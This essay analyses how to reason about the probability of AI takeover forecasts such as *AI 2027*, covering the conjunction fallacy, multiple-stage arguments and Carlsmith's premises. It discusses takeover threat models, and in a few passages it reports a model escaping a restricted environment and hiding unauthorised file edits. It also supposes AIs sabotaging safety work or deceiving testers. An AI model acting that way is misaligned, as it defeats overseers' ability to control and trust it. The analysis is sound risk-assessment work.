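Suppose someone who read *AI 2027* in 2025 imagined 1,000 equally likely futures, and later learned that AI had nearly doubled the pace of AI research. The table uses invented numbers.

| Kind of future | Number of futures | Number in which the news arrives | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes control by the scenario's route | 10 | 9 | 1% | 4% |
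| AI takes control by another route | 90 | 36 | 9% | 16% |
| AI advances fast and people keep control | 300 | 135 | 30% | 60% |
| AI advances slowly and people keep control | 600 | 45 | 60% | 20% |

After the news, 225 of the 1,000 futures remain possible. AI takes control in 45 of them, so the probability of a takeover by any route has risen from 10% to 20%. Nine of those 45 follow the scenario's route, so the probability of that route, given a takeover, has also risen from 10% to 20%. The probability of the detailed story is the product of these two, so it has risen from 1% to 4%.

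| Claim | Before | After | Difference | Ratio | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes control | 10% | 20% | +0.10 | 2 | 0.35 |
| AI takes control by the scenario's route | 1% | 4% | +0.03 | 4 | 0.62 |

The story's probability has risen by a larger factor than the outcome's, but by fewer percentage points. The story still has a 96% chance of being wrong.

A reader who says that events have made the story much more credible may therefore be right, since its probability has quadrupled. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the story is now likely, or that it is more likely than a takeover by any route, which has a probability of 20%. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the news because the story is "still only 4%", since the same news has doubled the probability of a takeover.

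### Where the 2008 theorem stops

The theorem from Crupi and colleagues covers only evidence that does not raise the probability of the plain claim. They describe the result as robust because, for such evidence, it doesn't depend on how we measure confirmation. Here the evidence doubles the plain claim's probability. It confirms the story more than the outcome by two of the theorem's six measures, the ratio and the log likelihood ratio, and confirms the outcome more by the other four.

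On the difference measure, the story can gain more than the outcome only if takeover by any other route becomes less likely. In the example, the probability of takeover by another route rises from 9% to 16%. For the story to gain more, the news would have had to raise the probability that a takeover, if it happens, follows the scenario's route from 10% to more than 55%.

When confirmation is measured by the log likelihood ratio, a person's starting point can also determine whether news confirms the story or the plain outcome more strongly. If a pessimist moves from a 60% chance of takeover to 90%, with the same change in the probability of the scenario's route, the story goes from 6% to 18%. That multiplies the story's odds by 3.4, while the odds of a takeover go up sixfold. The news therefore confirms the plain outcome more strongly for the pessimist, although the same sort of news can confirm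 the story more strongly for a sceptic.

This makes it harder to predict when readers will commit the fallacy. If their sense of support follows the ratio, events that match the scenario could make it seem more probable than its own ending, whereas if it follows the difference, the ending should still seem more probable. The version of the account that Tentori, Crupi and Russo tested in 2013 is less affected, because it concentrates on support for the added conjunct, here the scenario's route, which gains support on every measure. But nobody has asked readers of *AI 2027* how strongly they think recent events support the scenario or its ending.

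Some AI evidence does meet the theorem's conditions. Someone might give AI a 40% chance of eventually taking control, and think the risk is the same whether powerful AI comes early or late. News of fast progress might then raise their probability that a takeover, if it happens, will happen by 2030 from 10% to 50%. The probability of "AI takes control by 2030" rises from 4% to 20%, while that of "AI takes control" stays at 40%. On all six measures, the news confirms the dated claim more than the undated one.

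For that person, being "five months ahead" is strong evidence for the timing in *AI 2027* but no evidence for an eventual takeover. The AI Futures Project would reject the assumption behind this example. In its November update, it argues that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, which would make an early arrival more dangerous. People who agree about the pace of progress can therefore disagree about whether it makes a takeover more likely.

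### What did the rival stories predict?

When an event occurs, the relative odds of two stories change according to how strongly each one led us to expect it:

new odds = old odds × P(event given story 1) / P(event given story 2).

If both stories make the event equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. In the example with 1,000 futures, news of faster research arrives in 45% of the futures where AI takes control and 45% of those where AI advances fast but people stay in charge, so the odds between them are one to three both before and after the news. Takeover became more probable only because the news made slow progress much less probable. At those odds, the probability of takeover could rise no higher than 25%, even if later events ruled out slow progress completely.

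The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event up to the vote of October 2027. If any of those events happens, it equally supports the ending in which AI kills almost everyone and the one in which humans keep control. Before the vote, only other information, such as evidence about how well safety techniques work, can favour one ending over the other.

The overlap extends to people who reject the scenario altogether. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the world gradually, much as electricity did. In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop and looked for strong disagreements about the near future. The two camps recount in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that, to everyone's surprise, the search failed. Both sides expected AI to match or beat human experts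 on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and both thought it might still fail at everyday tasks such as booking a flight. A high benchmark score or a failed booking is therefore almost no evidence for one view over the other.

Other forecasts did differ. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts had also expected slower progress, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects. If METR is even roughly right about Anthropic, events already favour *AI 2027* over that forecast.

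We can also compare individual predictions. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI, presents its analysis with the AI Futures Project of a 2025 survey. Respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. *AI 2027* also overshot, so that miss doesn't count for or against the scenario compared with ordinary opinion. On revenue, respondents guessed about half the true total for the leading AI companies, while *AI 2027* came close for the largest one. This is better evidence that its authors understood something others had missed, but it concerns the business of AI, and a company can earn $20 billion a year without anyone losing control of AI.

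Suppose, by contrast, that researchers caught a leading AI system secretly sabotaging safety work. The chance of this happening might be 60% in futures where AI eventually takes control, 15% in those where AI advances fast and people stay in charge, and 5% in those where it advances slowly. For the reader who had already reached 20%, the discovery would raise the probability of takeover to about 55%, a larger increase than a long list of accurate benchmark forecasts would produce.

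### What people mean by "on track"

*AI 2027* is already false if we read it as a conjunction of everything in the text, because China did not pool its research on the scenario's schedule and the leading company does not have a long lead over its rivals. Anyone who says the scenario is on track must mean a looser claim.

Kokotajlo's claim is about pace. In the August update he wrote that things were still "roughly on track for AI 2027, just going a bit slower", and he estimated new dates from the scenario's timeline. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This is a sensible way to forecast a date if later steps slow by the same factor as earlier ones, but it doesn't help predict whether the coder's successors will turn on their developers.

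*Checking in on AI-2027* declared the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated". *AI 2027* had made them only about four months in advance, and a commenter replied that even a hardcore sceptic would probably not have predicted a much larger error. Another sceptic in the same discussion accepted nearly everything up to the end of 2026 but disagreed from Agent-2 onwards, an AI that can almost run AI research without people. These results therefore show that the scenario's authors read short-term trends well, which both commenters could accept without finding the ending any more probable.

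*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Aschenbrenner's earlier essay, which also predicted human-level AI by 2027, and finds three of its eight major predictions on track and one clearly wrong. Two different forecasts can both be on track for a while because they extend the same trends.

The strongest claim that events have made the story itself more probable comes from FutureSearch, a group that had doubted it. Its forecasters worked with the AI 2027 team on the original timeline forecasts and gave the most cautious dates. A year later, in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of them lists an "unnerving number of parallels" with real events and says they make later parts of the story more probable. This is a reasonable claim about confirmation. The forecaster did not mistake it for a high probability, and moved the expected date of superhuman coders only from 2032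 to 2031.

But some of the parallels are loose. In the story, the leading company sidelines individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the Pentagon labelled a whole company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused certain military uses, and a judge blocked the label. If that counts as a match, so would many other disputes between governments and AI companies, and some such dispute was likely in almost any future with powerful AI. The looser the standard for a match, the less each match should raise the scenario's probability. FutureSearch also notes that China has played little part so far, and rightly treats this as evidence against the role the story gives China.

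The parallel most relevant to takeover is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic said this ability emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* compares it with Agent-2 and puts it about a year ahead of the story. In one test, the model broke out of a restricted environment after researchers told it to try. In another, it edited files it was not supposed to touch, then hid the changes without being told to. Such concealment is more likely in futures where AI systems escape control than in futures where they don't, so it supports takeover itself, apart from the scenario's details, in a way that revenue and benchmark scores cannot. But the researchers noticed the concealment, published it and restricted access to the model, as we would also expect in a future where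 people stay in charge.

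## Can the catastrophe be probable when every detailed story of it is improbable?

Yes, because the probability of an outcome is the combined probability of all the routes to it. In a raffle with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 0.1% chance of winning, yet one of them is certain to win. A reader can therefore give the race ending of *AI 2027* a 0.1% chance and still think an AI takeover likely, since that figure is only a minimum for the probability of a takeover.

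To add up routes correctly, we have to count each possible future only once. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for two routes to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Let p₁ be the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the probability that it then takes over, and p₃ the probability that the AI in charge is misaligned. Even a well-aligned AI might not be corrigible, meaning that people could not correct it, and p₄ is the probability of that. Then

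p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The factor (1 − p₃) limits the second route to futures in which the AI is aligned, so no future counts twice. With invented values of 80%, 50%, 30% and 20%, the routes have probabilities of 12% and 5.6%, which add up to 17.6%. Someone who considered only the second route would give a figure less than a third of the total.

### Ten routes at 3% each

Suppose there are ten routes to a catastrophe, each with a probability of 3%. If they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, so the chance that at least one does is 26%. Real routes to an AI takeover are probably not independent, however, which changes the combined probability.

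| How the ten routes are linked | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 30% |
| They are independent | 26% |
| All need a condition that has a 10% chance, and each then has a 30% chance | 9.7% |
| They all happen or none does | 3% |

In the third row, the condition might be that AI systems learn to outwit the people who supervise them. Each route still has a 3% chance (10% × 30%), but the total cannot exceed 10%, however many routes anyone thinks of.

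Shared causes make a long story more probable than it would be if its steps were independent, which is why Marcus's calculation for *AI 2027* came out far too low. But they make it less probable that at least one of several routes happens, because the routes tend to succeed or fail together.

A measure against one bad outcome may also make another more likely, as Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out. If only governments and trusted companies could use the most powerful models, terrorists would find it harder to misuse them, but power would be more concentrated. So blocking a route with a 3% probability may lower the total probability of catastrophe by much less than three percentage points.

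### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the risk with an argument that is less detailed than a story but more detailed than a bare statement of the outcome. It has six premises about the period up to 2070 and doesn't mention any particular company, treaty or weapon. It concerns AI systems that would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

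Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column raises each estimate by ten percentage points, capped at 100%.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 50% |
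| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |
| **Product of all six** | **5.1%** | | **12.7%** |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

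Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each premise multiplies the final probability by two and a half, and subtracting ten points from each reduces it to 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether the probability of one of these premises is 40% or 50%, so they cannot use this method to distinguish a risk of 2% from a risk of 12%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

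Because the estimates are conditional, a premise that comes true drops out of the calculation. If the first two come true, the other four give a probability of 9.9%, provided we have learned nothing else. But we probably would have learned something else. For instance, if such systems arrived much earlier than Carlsmith expected, researchers would have had less time to make them safe, and the estimate for the third premise should be higher than 40%.

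Carlsmith calls the result a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that the second premise requires. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His 5% also excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power for themselves.

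### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. By the time Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets put his chance of passing the other two at 74%, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures.

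Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides the path to an event into stages, multiplies their probabilities and gets a number that is too small. He gives three reasons why this happens:

- **People don't judge later stages conditionally.** A candidate who has passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than we thought, so the fifth should look easier than it did at the start.
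- **They overlook alternatives.** An event may be able to happen without some of the stages on the list.
- **They avoid extreme probabilities.** Anyone who gives every stage 50% will reach 1.6% after six stages and 0.1% after ten, whatever the subject.

Yudkowsky originally called the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that such arguments may be more persuasive to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy. These readers have correctly learned that a story with many steps is improbable, but they may wrongly conclude that its ending must be improbable too.

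Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid as long as each probability takes the earlier stages into account. Suppose a box contains either ten red pens or ten blue pens, and both are equally likely. The chance that the first three pens we take out are all blue is a half. Someone who gave each pen a 50% chance would get one eighth, because they overlooked that one blue pen shows that the rest are blue.

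Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out alternatives because he thought one route was far more likely than any other. He also wanted to see more examples of the method's results before anyone called it a fallacy. According to a comment reposted under Yudkowsky's essay, the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting competition, used the method all the time. One famous failure is weak evidence against it, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

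### Did the number of steps produce Carlsmith's 5%?

Nate Soares suspects that it did. He argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that if people try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their answer will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two.

Carlsmith had anticipated this worry and included a version with three premises:

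| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| **Product** | **4.6%** | **77%** |

Halving the number of steps hardly changed Carlsmith's answer. This is weak evidence, because he tried to keep the two versions consistent and doubted that the exercise removed much bias. But someone who gave each of three steps a 50% chance would have got 12.5%, and Carlsmith's figure is much lower. He thought that safe AI might not be especially hard to build and that, if it was, people would probably contain the damage.

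Soares's answer is 17 times as high as Carlsmith's. The first premise accounts for only a factor of 1.3, so most of the gap comes from disagreement about how hard it will be to align and stop AI. When Soares tried the version with six premises, his answer fell from 77% to 69%. He took this as a sign that he was making the same mistake, though the effect was small.

A survey in Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives another indication of the size of the effect. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject to judge six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that human-level AI is invented, and also to estimate the overall risk directly. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while the product of their average answers for the six steps was 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Dividing the question into steps therefore lowered the estimate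 by a fifth to a quarter. The effect could be larger in other settings, because the same people answered both ways and may have tried to be consistent, but it would have to be far larger to explain a gap between 5% and 77%.

Conditional judgments can still go badly wrong when someone is trying to make them. Harms criticises a blogger's estimate that there is a 2.6% chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. The blogger multiplied five probabilities:

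- People build AI that could seize power (90%).
- Ordinary training fails to align it (30%).
- Better methods also fail (30%).
- No near miss leads to a worldwide shutdown (40%).
- The AI is able to defeat humanity (80%).

The blogger said that each figure assumed the earlier failures had happened. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is harder than the blogger expected, so better methods should be more likely to fail too. The blogger still gave both kinds of method the same 70% chance of success. If better methods had a 60% chance of failing after ordinary training failed, instead of 30%, the total would double to 5.2%.

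Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out, such as people using an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, or competition gradually pushing humans out of power. The blogger had given misuse a separate probability of 8%. The 2.6% therefore covers only one kind of catastrophe, and an estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route would start from about 10%.

### How the same survey can give 1.6%

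Bates's headline estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, far below the 18.7% from multiplying the average answers. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of 5,000 simulated forecasts. Each forecast was made by randomly picking one respondent's answer to each of the six steps and multiplying the six answers together. Just over half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

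Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no signs of alien civilisations. The method gives low answers a lot of influence. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step, even at 100%, cannot raise that result.

A two-step example shows where the headline figure comes from. Suppose half the respondents give each step a probability of 10% and the other half give it 90%. Pairing the answers for the two steps at random and multiplying them produces four equally common results: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, and the geometric mean of all four is 9%. But their ordinary mean is 25%, which is also the product of the average answers, 50% and 50%.

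To estimate how likely the catastrophe is, we should use the ordinary mean. Imagine 200 planets, half with a 1% risk of catastrophe and half with a 50% risk. We would expect one catastrophe in the first group and 50 in the second, so a planet picked at random has a 25.5% risk. The geometric mean of 1% and 50% is only about 7%, and an insurer who used it to set prices would charge too little to cover the claims.

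The ordinary mean of Bates's artificial forecasts is around 15%, so the survey doesn't show that the risk is 1.6% unless we have a separate reason to prefer the geometric mean. Bates acknowledges that people could dispute which average gives fair betting odds, and puts more weight on the finding that we probably live in a low-risk world. That finding is compatible with an overall risk of 15%, because a few very dangerous possibilities can contribute most of the risk.

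The change of method matters more in the paper about aliens. The *average number* of civilisations can be huge even if there is a good chance that none exist, so it is a poor guide to whether we should expect to see any. Bates is averaging probabilities of catastrophe, so the result is already an estimate of how likely catastrophe is.

Random mixing also removes any correlation between one person's answers to different steps. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to align may also think it will be easy to contain. In the two-step example, if everyone who gives a low answer to one step also gives a low answer to the other, the only results are 1% and 81%. The ordinary mean rises from 25% to 41%, while the geometric mean stays at 9%. Bates describes the method as "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated.

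### Many ways to fail

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) argues that survival requires many things to go right, and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He was replying to people who had assumed that he was predicting one narrow path to disaster. A leading AI developer would need a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, researchers would have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers would have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. "Disjunctive" means that failing to meet any one of these requirements could be enough for disaster.

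If ruin follows when anything on the list goes wrong, then survival requires everything on it to go right. The disjunctive argument for ruin is therefore a conjunctive argument about survival, like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and it can go wrong in the ways Yudkowsky described.

If survival required five independent successes, each with a 60% chance, its probability would be about 8%. But the successes probably aren't independent, as Soares accepts, because a world competent enough to achieve one is more likely to achieve the others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is highly competent, in which case each success has a 95% chance. Otherwise each has a 51% chance, so the overall chance of each is still about 60%. Survival then has a probability of 18%. With ten requirements instead of five, it falls to 12%, compared with 0.6% if the successes were independent.

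**Alternatives.** Soares also accepts that some items can make up for others, as when a very good technical solution works even though governments cooperate badly. In the comments on Carlsmith's report, he gives a shorter example, stressing that the numbers aren't his own, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). The probability of getting all three is 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that people might survive without all three. If they had even a 20% chance of surviving when something was missing, their total chance would be 38%.

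The commenter titotal objects that every item on Soares's list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If that premise had a probability of 60%, ruin by this kind of route couldn't be more than 60% likely, however many ways there were for alignment to fail. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, defends the premise by pointing to Go, where AI went from its first win against a professional player to being unbeatable by humans in about a year.

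MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also supports the premise with a disjunctive argument. It lists several advantages that AI could have over human scientists, such as speed and mathematical ability, and argues that many of these would each be enough for AI to outperform people quickly. But these are mostly advantages in thinking. If an AI needed slow physical experiments or the cooperation of many people to take over, they might all fall short for the same reason. The title of a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), likewise suggests that the argument depends largely on a few shared premises.

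Listing routes can also inflate an estimate, as we would expect from the experiments on unpacking. Suppose there are 20 mutually exclusive routes, each with a true probability of 0.5%, for a total of 10%. Someone who is uncomfortable writing anything below 2% will give each route 2% and get 40%. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, makes this point and adds that people rarely add up the probabilities. They just call the argument disjunctive, so nobody sees how probable each route would have to be.

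Harms gives another example of the same mistake, although he agrees with Soares about the danger. Someone might reason that humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, and assign each year a seemingly generous 99% chance of survival. The chance of catastrophe within the century would then be 63%, simply because the person chose a round number and applied it to all hundred years.

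### Does survival need every safeguard or only one?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide up the future in almost the opposite way from Soares. They describe four main ways for humanity to survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us.
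- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that does want to destroy us.

Any one of these safeguards would be enough for survival, so a catastrophe requires all four to fail. The table compares their calculation with one in which survival requires all four. Each probability assumes that the calculation has reached that safeguard.

| Chance that each safeguard works | Catastrophe if one safeguard is enough | Catastrophe if all four are necessary |
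|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 94% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 34% |

Someone who gives each of four independent safeguards a 50% chance of failing could defend a risk of 6% or 94%, depending only on whether catastrophe requires all of them to fail or just one. Carlsmith says something similar in his replies to Soares. Some arguments do need many separate things to be true, and a good breakdown should include every step the argument needs and no others.

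The truth probably lies between the two structures. A ban would be enough by itself, but only if the world agreed that AI was a threat, no country or company defected, and the ban held for as long as the danger lasted, which Cappelen and colleagues take to be thousands of years. So each safeguard may require several things to go right. A single cause could also defeat more than one safeguard. For example, an AI that was good at deceiving its testers might hide bad goals during training and then escape detection once it was in use.

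Even with four chances to survive, getting the risk very low is hard. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that if there is an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will work, there must be at least a 75% chance that alignment or detection will work to keep the risk below 5%. A reader who no longer expects scientific barriers to stop AI, and who gives a lasting ban a 20% chance, would need to be about 94% confident in alignment or detection to reach the same 5% target.

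## What are detailed scenarios good for, and how should their probability be judged?

Writing a detailed scenario can expose gaps in an argument or a plan, and readers can later check the details against events. However, the scenario is a poor guide to how likely a catastrophe is.

### What detail adds

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project argues that anyone who proposes an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. While drafting a later scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either country built a superhuman coder. The team realised that a robust agreement would need ways to check that both sides were complying, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. It added a crash programme to develop that technology to the scenario, and changed its own policy priorities.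 Someone who wrote only that "the two countries should agree to a pause" could easily have missed the problem.

The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid. A bad blueprint can rule the firm out, but a good one doesn't show that the firm deserves the contract. Similarly, repeated failure to write a plausible story in which a policy succeeds is a warning sign, while writing one shows only that the policy could work. The evidence for this method is mostly the team's own experience.

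The team also acknowledges that people who write out a scenario in detail may overestimate its likelihood, because they find it easier to picture than futures they haven't written about. Tetlock's experts had the same problem with the futures they imagined for Canada. Writing a scenario may therefore make people worse at judging its probability, even though it helps them find gaps.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a claim with more content is less probable. In a passage that appears in the Korean blog post *서술의 확률과 수학적 확률은 다르다*, Popper compares "it will rain on Friday" (*a*) with "it will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" (*ab*). If Ct is a claim's content and *p* its probability, then

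Ct(*a*) ≤ Ct(*ab*) and *p*(*a*) ≥ *p*(*ab*).

The longer forecast is also easier to refute, since bad weather on Saturday is enough to prove it wrong. Suppose rain on Friday has a 60% chance, and a fine Saturday has a 50% chance if it does rain. The forecast of rain on Friday then has a 40% chance of being wrong, while the forecast of rain on Friday and a fine Saturday has a 70% chance.

Popper considered this a strength. Lee and Pawitan (2020), in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*, say he thought that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and that the degree to which tests corroborate it cannot be a probability. Lee and Pawitan think the conjunction fallacy largely vindicates him, because it shows the limits of probability as a measure of how well evidence supports a claim. But someone deciding whether to cancel a picnic still needs to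 know the probability of rain, however well tests have corroborated the forecaster's theory.

Refuting a detailed scenario may barely change the probability of its ending. China's failure to pool its AI research on the schedule in *AI 2027*, for example, hardly affects the probability of an AI takeover. A failed detail counts against the argument behind a scenario only if the argument depends on that detail. The AI Futures Project concedes that a scenario doesn't show which details are essential or how confident its authors are in each, and suggests explaining this in footnotes and supplements.

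### Should a scenario have a probability?

Planners have disagreed for decades about whether to give scenarios probabilities. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn's work at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Kahn described possible paths to nuclear war as hypothetical sequences of events and gave them no probabilities. Around 1970, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Shell began to use "scenario" to mean a future state of the world, regardless of the steps that led to it. Wilson's team gave its scenarios probabilities, but Wack refused to because he thought numbers would make them look like forecasts.

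Wack's followers added that managers should treat all scenarios as equally likely, so that they plan for each one. They also found that teams could agree on plausible stories but rarely on probabilities. However, treating scenarios as equally likely is a judgment about probability, and a strange one if one story has three steps and another has ten.

Millett worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with probabilities, and found that managers tended to favour scenarios that suited their wishes or their company's culture. Asking for probabilities made them explain their assumptions and consider likely futures they disliked. At the research organisation Battelle, Millett and colleagues built scenarios from up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes. Experts estimated the probability of each outcome and how it would affect the others, and a computer program then found combinations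 that fitted together. Even with two outcomes per factor, 24 factors allow nearly 17 million combinations, so a typical combination is extremely improbable.

Millett recommends probabilities when an organisation has the time, money and expertise to use them well. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) also want planners to move beyond choosing between the two camps.

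Recent AI scenarios for policymakers tend to follow Wack. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which misaligned systems pose severe risks. It gives no likelihoods. It also says that the real future will include elements of each scenario, so any probabilities it gave would not need to add up to 100%. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, likewise presents five scenarios as starting points for testing policies.

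Planners who avoid "probable" often ask for "plausible" futures instead, hoping this will encourage people to consider more extreme possibilities. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this by asking 264 people with university degrees for high and low estimates of British house prices and Covid deaths that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". For the median house price, the average gap between the high and low estimates was about £76,000 with "probable", £91,000 with "plausible" and £193,000 with "surprising". A follow-up questionnaire showed people took "probable" and "plausible" to mean much the same thing. The participants were not professional planners, but the result suggests that calling a scenario "plausible" does little to stop readers from treating it as a forecast.

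Whether planners need a probability depends on the decision. A hospital can test its backup generator without estimating the chance of a power cut, but it needs at least a rough estimate to decide whether to buy one. If a £1 million generator would prevent £100 million of harm in a power cut, it is worth buying when the chance of a power cut during its lifetime is above 1%. The hospital should use the probability of a power cut from any cause, because the generator works as well after a storm as after a cyberattack. But a measure that protects against only one cause has to be judged by the probability of that cause.

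### Which methods reduce the error?

One well-known remedy is to ask about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that a median of 87% of people made the Linda error when they ranked statements by probability, compared with 17% when they estimated frequencies. But results varied greatly between studies, and in one of them 85% still made the error when estimating frequencies. Nearly half of the improvement seems to come from giving numbers instead of ranks.

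Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*, noticed that the frequency questions also differed from the probability questions in mentioning a group of 100 women. When every version mentioned the group, 57% of people erred with frequencies, 56% with percentages and 88% with ranks. In a second experiment, people filled in blanks of the form "__ out of __", and the error rate with frequencies fell to 33%, compared with 71% for percentages. Frequencies may therefore help partly because they make it easier to see that one group contains the other.

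People who see only one of the two statements cannot make that comparison. *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) was a collaboration between two opponents in the debate, with Mellers as arbiter. It found that asking for frequencies did not by itself eliminate the error. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 Americans. One group estimated that 9.9 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, while another estimated that 18.8 were bank tellers and feminists. A similar problem about a man named James produced no such effect. Readers of scenarios usually see only the detailed version, so they may make the same error as in the Linda problem.

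Money and discussion also help people avoid the conjunction fallacy. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave 361 students the two statements about Linda. Some answered alone, and others discussed the problem in pairs or threes before choosing individually. In half of the conditions, students could earn $4 for the correct answer. The table shows how many students chose the conjunction.

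| | No reward for the correct answer | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

These figures don't justify Charness and colleagues' broad conclusion that the fallacy is not a serious concern for economics. The students who could win money also learned that there was a correct answer, which may have prompted them to look for a catch. The experiment used one short problem, and a person choosing at random would have been right half the time. Rewards are also hard to apply to forecasts of human extinction, because nobody could be paid for a correct prediction of it.

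Repeated practice can help people avoid the conjunction fallacy. In *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, 157 people bet on rolls of a die, and the share who chose the conjunction fell from 61% to 29% over 30 rounds. Forecasters of an AI takeover have no comparable series of cases to learn from.

An experiment with marbles may be the most relevant to stories with many steps. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 41 students learn what share of the marbles in each of four boxes was coloured. The students then judged the probability of particular results of drawing one marble from each of two boxes. Those who had to remember their estimates for the single boxes overestimated the combined probabilities by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for those who could see their earlier estimates on the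 screen. The second group also made fewer conjunction errors (41% compared with 58%), but that difference could be due to chance.

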